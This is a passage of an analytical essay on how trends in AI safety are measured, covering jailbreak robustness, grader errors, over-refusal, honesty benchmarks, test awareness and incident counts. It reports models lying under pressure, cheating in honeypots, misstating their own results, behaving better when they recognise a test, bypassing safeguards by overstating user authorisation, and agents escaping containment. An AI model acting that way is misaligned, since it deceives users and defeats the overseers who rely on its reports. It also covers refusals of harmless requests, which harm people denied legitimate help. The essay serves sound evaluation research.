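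AISI acknowledges that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and categories measured. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attackers), says recent models from different companies took experts between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. If AISI had compared its first system with a recent one that took 30 minutes, it would have reported a threefold gain. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and adds that the attackers keep getting better. Faster attackers would make the same defence look weaker each year, so expert time could understate how much the models have improved.

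The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. That suggests no improvement when compared with the seven hours for biology, but another large gain when compared with the ten minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology. Neither comparison is sound without an earlier time for hacking requests to the same developer's models.

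FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures cost in dollars instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on four models. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
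|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, which FAR.AI gives in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are only lower bounds. If one random attack in 333 worked, a test of 1,000 attacks would still have no successes about 5% of the time. The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. The low costs for the other two models are firmer evidence because FAR.AI found jailbreaks for them.

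This comparison is useful for ranking companies at one date but poorly suited to tracking the best-defended models over time, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already scored zero and their successors could not do better. For Grok, the trend depends on the area. In biology, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

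### Attack and defence on one scale

Hours and dollars measure only the attacker's effort. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) argue that experiments with a fixed amount of compute support only limited conclusions, because the success rate could change drastically with more compute for the attack, more compute for the defence or a larger model. They varied all three and found that attacks gained more from extra compute than defensive training did, although the trends suggested that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

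Such a comparison needs an exchange rate. Suppose that, to keep the same success rate, an attacker's compute A must grow with the defender's compute D as

A ∝ Dᵏ

If k is 0.5, a defender who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend ten times as much. A chart of attack success at a fixed budget would show steady improvement every year, even though the defender's spending had to grow by a larger factor than the attacker's. If k is above 1, the attacker's spending has to grow by the larger factor. A developer can afford a k below 1 for some time, because it pays for training once and the training protects against every attacker.

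Defenders can also use more compute while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them against the attacks. The models became more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate tended towards zero, though with "important exceptions". Reasoning time is therefore another hidden choice in trend claims, since a new model may resist attacks better partly because it thinks for longer by default. This setting can matter more than the model's version. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found that turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a fall of 45 percentage points in the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

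Later researchers found limits to the benefit of longer reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that it also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made models less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute helps most when a model is already robust. Companies that have invested heavily in safety training would therefore gain most from longer reasoning, which could widen the gap between the best-defended models and the rest.

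### Old attacks and new models

Even when every model faces the same attacks, the way evaluators choose those attacks can create an apparent trend. Suppose an old and a new model are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of the same 1,000 attacks. An evaluator collects the 100 attacks that broke the old model and tries them on the new one. The old model refuses none of them and the new one refuses about 90. If the evaluator had instead collected the attacks that broke the new model, the old model would have looked more robust.

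The fixed test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected". Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This makes it less likely that Astra did well only because it had learned one attacker's patterns, but the prompts could still be unusually hard for the older models. 0DIN's count has a similar weakness if its catalogue consists mainly of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Developers also patch attacks that circulate widely, which makes users safer from those attacks without necessarily making new ones harder to find.

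Adaptive tests avoid this problem by building new attacks for each model. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests to compare three Claude models released at different times.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One attempt, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

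The fixed templates hardly ever worked, so a company that tested only those could truthfully report near-perfect resistance. Adaptive search still succeeded on 5 to 9% of requests. Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell with Fable 5.1, with the largest drop against the simple attack that gets no feedback.

Franco used a newer AI model to attack Fable 5.1 in the adaptive test and did not rerun the test on Fable 5 with that model, so some of the apparent decline could come from a stronger attacker. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under adaptive search (5.5% against 10.2%), and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

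Cisco's data show a similar gap between simple and persistent attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally robust to single-message attacks, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time. However, three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones.

### What counts as a success

Jailbreak tests need a grader to judge whether each response was harmful. Early automatic graders often counted any response that wasn't a refusal as harmful, even if it would be useless to an attacker. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, instead scored how specific and convincing the harmful help was. On a test based on StrongREJECT, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976 and the newer GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, according to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. The score fell 10%, but the shortfall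 from a perfect score of 1 grew fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.122.

Grading errors can also create or hide a trend. If a share α of attacks really succeed, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. One system still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

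Grader false positives matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts. If the true success rate falls from 20% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 22% to 5.9%, so a 20-fold improvement looks roughly fourfold. Most of the attempts still counted as successful would be grading errors.

Franco reduced this problem by using five AI graders from different companies and requiring four to agree. The strictest grader confirmed 20% of the responses that an initial scorer had flagged, and the most lenient confirmed 67%. The combined results for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced show that the apparent trend depends on how many graders must agree.

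| Graders who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% | −5% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% | +8% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% | +42% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | +200% |

Fable 5 is the most robust of the three under every rule, but whether Fable 5.1 is more robust than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule.

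Even with a good grader, a jailbreak test is unreliable if its requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study's 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that some were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category. A model that learns to answer reasonable questions will seem to become less safe on such a test.

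People also disagree about whether individual cases count as jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that the bypass was not a real jailbreak.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a falling rate is evidence of better judgment only if the model has not also started refusing more harmless requests. Even a small increase in these refusals affects many people. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a safeguard that blocks an extra 1% of harmless requests blocks about 100 of them for every malicious request sent.

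Developers can choose where to set this trade-off. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, separate models that detect dangerous content, and adjusts how clearly safe a request must look to get through. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the classifiers would block more harmless requests. Training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in tests, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

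In Franco's results, Fable 5 responded to only 56% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Success rates across all prompts are the right ones for judging protection, since an unanswered request does no harm. But the rates among answered prompts suggest that Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came mostly from answering less often. The attack without feedback succeeded less often on Fable 5 even among answered prompts, at 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

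OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Together, these results are much better evidence of progress than a refusal rate alone. However, they apply to the model itself, not to the extra safeguards around it, which OpenAI warned would sometimes slow or block legitimate work at launch.

### Late-2026 figures from the developers

The leading developers now report several different measures of robustness.

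| Model | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Share of cybersecurity jailbreak requests refused | 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of n adaptive attacks | higher than for earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Share of attacks hidden in outside content, such as web pages, that fail | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Severity of the worst known jailbreak | no evidence of a critical one |

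The second metric is the most informative for a trend because OpenAI plots it against the number of attempts, so readers can choose the number that matches the attacker they worry about. On the third metric, an average per attempt, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, so that product should be harder to break than the scores suggest.

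Anthropic reports the severity of jailbreaks for Fable 5.1 with its classifiers in place, and says these classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Severity is a sensible measure for a company trying to prevent catastrophes, but it would not show a rise in less serious jailbreaks like the one Franco found. The result also depends on how long people have searched, since a critical jailbreak doesn't affect it until someone finds it.

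## Have models become more honest?

A model may give a false answer because it learned something untrue, because it is stating a guess as fact, or because it is contradicting what it says when it has no reason to lie. In a person, these would be a mistake, a bluff and a lie. Learning more facts reduces mistakes, but a well-informed model can still bluff or lie.

These behaviours can change in different directions within a single release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, with earlier models, and its results could support a headline that Claude had become either more or less honest. When asked factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (a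 business's standing instructions to a model) asked for claims it knew to be false, it more often complied if the harm seemed low. But it was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

### Measuring lies separately from mistakes

The 2022 benchmark TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model can raise its score by learning more facts, so the score reflects knowledge as well as honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without that pressure.

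Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To find the model's belief, the researchers ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. The researchers also send a "pressure prompt", such as a request for a press statement in which a falsehood would be convenient. An AI grader identifies which version of the claim each reply supports, and a program compares the results. A reply to the pressure prompt that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

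The true poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that writes 4% is wrong but honest if it believes that figure, and lying if it knows the true rate.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure used in MASK, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by an earlier false statement. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so a new model's score would improve if it misled people by leaving things out where its predecessor had lied outright.

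Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and highlighted the lie rates of ten.

| Developer | Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 53.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 48.6% |
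| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 63.0% |

Among 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Rank correlations use only the order of the models, so Lewis's objection to treating score gaps as meaningful does not apply. But the correlations compare small models with large ones, not old models with new ones. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, which can improve over time even as compute grows.

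The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lied, so evasive replies and examples on which the model has no consistent belief both count as honest. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of examples and a large one in 90%, and both lie in 40% of those cases. Their lie rates across all examples are then 20% and 36%. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples with a consistent belief removes this difference. Ren and colleagues do this when they study whether models that value honesty more lie less.

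Honesty scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. Adding a system prompt that asked for honest and truthful answers raised the score by 12.2 percentage points for one Llama 2 model and by 8.8 for a larger one. Both gains were larger than the 6.8-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that changed its default instructions between two releases could therefore make the newer model appear more honest even if the model itself had not improved.

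### Errors per question and errors per answer

A factual quiz doesn't measure honesty, because it records whether an answer is wrong but not whether the model believed it. Abstentions give some evidence about bluffing, since a model that never declines to answer must sometimes be guessing. But how much they affect the "hallucination rate", the usual name for the share of confident false answers, depends on the analyst's choice of denominator.

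OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
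| Right answers per question | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Wrong answers per question | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong answers per attempted answer | 54% | 76% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

The newer model is slightly less accurate but does better on all the other measures, by very different amounts. It made about a third as many errors per question, but more than half the answers it gave were still wrong. The error rate per question shows how many false statements a model produces across the whole test. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the error rate per attempt.

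The last measure can change oddly over time. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. Its successor learns the answers to 25 of those 50 and is otherwise the same.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers per attempted answer | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 37.5% | 55% |

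An analyst could report that hallucinations had stayed level, fallen by a third or risen by almost half. The successor is the better model, since it knows more and makes no new errors. Its rate in the last row rises only because it abstains on fewer questions.

Artificial Analysis uses a measure of this kind in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article. The second ranking shows that Fable 5 often answered when it didn't know, but it didn't necessarily give more wrong answers overall than the 14 models ranked above it.

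### How a penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking

Most benchmarks report only the share of right answers, which rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that one gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the other nine gave none. Under that scoring, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that admits ignorance has no chance. A rise in accuracy can therefore come from more knowledge or from more guessing.

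Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model gets the best score by following the instruction. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 75% it costs 3. (The paper's text gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

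The penalty can reverse the ranking of real models. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, while o3 had 59% and 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Their scores per 100 questions are then as follows.

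| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 47 | 59 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 42 | 48 |
| 50% | 1 | 31 | 26 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 | −40 |

The ranking changes at a threshold of 41%. That figure has a simple meaning. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so 12 / (12 + 17), or 41%, of its extra answers were right. In general, if one model gives ΔR more right answers and ΔW more wrong ones than another, it scores higher whenever

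t < ΔR / (ΔR + ΔW)

For the SimpleQA pair, the same calculation gives 2 / (2 + 49), or 4%. gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer even slightly worse than no answer. The choice between o1 and o3 is closer. o3 might suit someone looking for leads that are easy to check, while o1 would be better for someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

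Neither the companies nor the evaluators had told these models about a penalty for wrong answers, so the scores show how the models' existing behaviour would fare under one, not how well they could adapt to it. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold for this reason. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best at some thresholds and one that answers more readily scores best at others, but if the penalty were stated, a single model could score best at all of them by abstaining more as the threshold rises. Running the same questions at several thresholds would also show whether a new model had become better at judging what it knows or only more reluctant to answer.

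OpenAI points out that a weaker model can sometimes recognize the limits of its knowledge more easily. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori, but a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. A model with more knowledge can therefore give more wrong answers where it should have admitted ignorance, even if the developer hasn't made it more willing to guess.

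### When models recognise the test

An honesty test can also come to measure something different while its questions and scoring stay the same. If models notice more often that they are being tested, and are more honest when they notice, their scores will improve even if they are no more honest with users than before.

Recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, from capability evaluations, which test what it can do. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported this in a research note published in METR's *Notes* on November 16, 2026, after using AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. The models often noticed that the environment looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt them into misbehaving. A model that can pick out alignment tests could behave well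 in those alone, rather than in everything it recognises as a test.

The effect on a trend is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises, a its lie rate in those cases and d its lie rate elsewhere, including in real use. Then

measured lie rate = r × a + (1 − r) × d

Suppose a is 5% and d is 30%. If r rises from 20% to 80% between two generations, the measured rate falls from 25% to 10%. The models would still lie to users 30% of the time.

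Recognition matters only if a and d differ, and the available evidence suggests that they differ much more for some models than for others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an obvious honeypot where they could take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53% and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was therefore 23 points lower than Fable 5.1's without the line and 46 points lower with it.

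Other results in the same post make the smaller improvement doubtful too. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on peralice's wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. In some honeypot runs it misstated the numbers in its own code, so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was raising false alarms. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single ordinary task isn't enough to establish a rate.

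Test recognition could also bias results the other way. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may be more likely to say something false. Ren and colleagues left clear role-play and silly examples out of MASK because these might not trigger genuine deceit. A model that is better at recognizing tests could still treat some of the remaining examples as fiction, and its lie rate would then overstate how often it lies to users.

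The simplest way to separate a real gain in honesty from better test recognition is to repeat peralice's comparison on every generation of models, with and without a statement that the task is a test. If honesty has improved, newer models should lie less in both conditions. A growing gap between the conditions would suggest better test recognition, although an explicit statement may affect a model more than its own suspicion does.

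When a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour alone can be too little to judge its alignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead suppress the signals that represent being in a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests rose from 0% to about 8%. Suppression is a more direct test than adding a sentence to the prompt, but it can disturb other parts of the model's reasoning. Suppressing unrelated signals of similar strength would show how much of the change came from that disturbance.

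Researchers can also look for dishonesty where models have little reason to suspect a test, such as in ordinary capability tasks or records of real use. If models improve on honeypots but not in those settings, the improvement probably comes from models recognizing the test.

Developers already report how often models recognise tests, but readers also need to know how that recognition changes the models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives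 little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the other scores for the effect of awareness. OpenAI also acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

### Honesty figures in 2026 system cards

Anthropic reports factual hallucinations, false premises, MASK results and invented inputs separately, which avoids much of the confusion between mistakes, bluffs and lies. The figures still have different denominators. The percentages below for Mythos Preview and the two 4.6 models come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

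| Model | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% honest on MASK | prompts that press the model to lie |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% honest on MASK | prompts that press the model to lie |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% honest on MASK | prompts that press the model to lie |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% free of invented inputs | prompts that rely on something missing, such as a tool or an attachment |
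| Claude Mythos 5.1 | net accuracy slightly below Mythos 5, within error bars | factual questions answered from memory |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | safeguards bypassed in fewer than 0.01% of cases | responses that Anthropic monitored in internal use |

The MASK scores look like a large advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose lie rate of 26.6% in 2025 corresponds to a score of 73.4%. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because Anthropic may have used different settings or a different grader. In the original study, automatic labels agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time, so a remaining lie rate of 4.6% could consist largely of grading errors. Scores also did not rise with every release. The 4.6 models scored lower than an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview reversed that decline, and Mythos 5.1 was again less honest under pressure.

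The figure for invented inputs comes from tests with two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs a tool the model doesn't have, and the other refers to attachments or details that the user never supplied. The 15.2% failure rate applies to such prompts, not to ordinary conversations. If one request in 50 had something missing, the rate across all requests would be about 0.3%.

Net accuracy counts right answers and deducts for wrong ones. If Anthropic subtracts one point for each wrong answer, answering a question raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and the additional answers that Mythos 5.1 gave were right about half the time. A user who wants a model to answer only when it is more confident than that would prefer Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1 gets more questions right.

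The monitoring figure has the most realistic denominator, because it comes from actual work. In some of those cases Mythos 5.1 got around a safeguard by overstating what the user had authorised, a form of dishonesty that neither MASK nor a factual quiz would detect. But the count includes only what the monitoring caught, so if it falls in later models, they could be deceiving less or hiding it better. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected.

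## Measuring safety relative to capability, usage and harm

Anthropic's monitoring figure measures misbehaviour per response. Other analysts count incidents, or compare a model's safety score with the score they would expect given its ability. The same systems can look safer or more dangerous depending on the measure. Analysts can also weight each incident by the damage it does, which matters more as AI systems become able to do more damage.

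### Adjusting for capability

Many safety benchmarks reward knowledge and reasoning, so more capable models usually score higher on them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of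 0.68 with one another.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
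| Not echoing the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and the benchmarks' names didn't reliably show which ones. Two common measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, differed widely in their correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 for root mean square calibration error but above 0.95 for the Brier score.

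The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time but always reports 99%. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.24 is worse than the overconfident second model's 0.098. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

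An analyst can use the relationship between capability and safety across models to adjust a safety score. Suppose truthfulness scores follow the line 40 + 0.5 × capability, and a developer's new model raises capability from 60 to 80 and truthfulness from 70 to 82. The line gives 80 for the new model, so 10 of the 12 points gained are expected from the rise in capability, and 2 are extra. The adjusted figure helps in deciding where to put research effort, since problems that shrink with scale need less effort than those that persist or grow.

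The other 10 points are still a gain, because someone who asks a model for medical information benefits from fewer misconceptions whether safety research or a larger training run removed them. Ren and colleagues counter that the same increase in capability also makes models more useful for attacks, as the WMDP results suggest, so overall risk may not fall. That is a good reason not to call a model "safer" based on its TruthfulQA score, but the improvement in truthfulness is still real.

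Adjusting for capability can also hide the effects of safety work. If the developers with the most capable models also do the most safety training, the effects of that training will look like effects of capability. The correlations also cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training methods change. This seems especially wise for jailbreaks, which leading developers have since worked hard to prevent. A year later, the MASK study did a similar test, comparing honesty with training compute.

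### Incident counts and exposure

Incident counts measure what happens outside the benchmarks, but they mix three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose people give AI agents 1 million tasks in one year, the agents misbehave in 10 of them, and a fifth of those incidents become public, resulting in 2 reports. The next year, people give them 10 million tasks, the agents misbehave in 40, and half of those incidents become public, resulting in 20 reports. Reports have risen tenfold and incidents fourfold, while the rate of misbehavior has fallen by 60%, from 10 per million tasks to 4.

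Without usage figures, a rise in reports is hard to interpret. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, citing the Guardian, describes a study that found nearly 700 cases and a fivefold rise in reported misbehaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Assuming reporting habits stayed the same, the rate of misbehaviour per use would have risen by two-thirds if use of agents tripled over those months, and halved if use grew tenfold.

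OpenAI changed how it reports incidents. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It published six of these together in September because it had adopted a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI had found those six during training or evaluation over the previous months, and an outside analyst called the process "internal and voluntary" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). In early October, chief executive Sam Altman said that more disclosures were coming (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*), so the count was going to rise regardless of how the agents behaved next.

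A chart of the 19 cases by publication date would therefore show a rise in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in late spring followed by a fall. The fall is no better as evidence than the rise, because counts for the most recent months are always likely to be incomplete. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated "critical".

What counts as one incident also varies. OpenAI left out a case in which its agents took over a German wiki because it was "similar" to others it had shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that it involved more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that outside researchers found at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached. An analyst could count all this as one incident,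 a dozen or thousands.

Public databases of AI incidents differ in what they include and what they count as one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from news articles, so its totals partly depend on press coverage. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers breaches at several companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes two cases that companies shared anonymously, and warns that there could be more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

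Dividing by usage removes the effect of growth in usage, but the analyst has to choose a unit of use. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each step. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.2% on a 20-step task and 2% on a 200-step task. If people move from 20-step to 200-step tasks, the rate per task rises about tenfold even though the rate per step hasn't changed. A low rate can also produce a large total. At Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01%, 100 million responses could include up to 10,000 cases.

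### Software flaws in 2026

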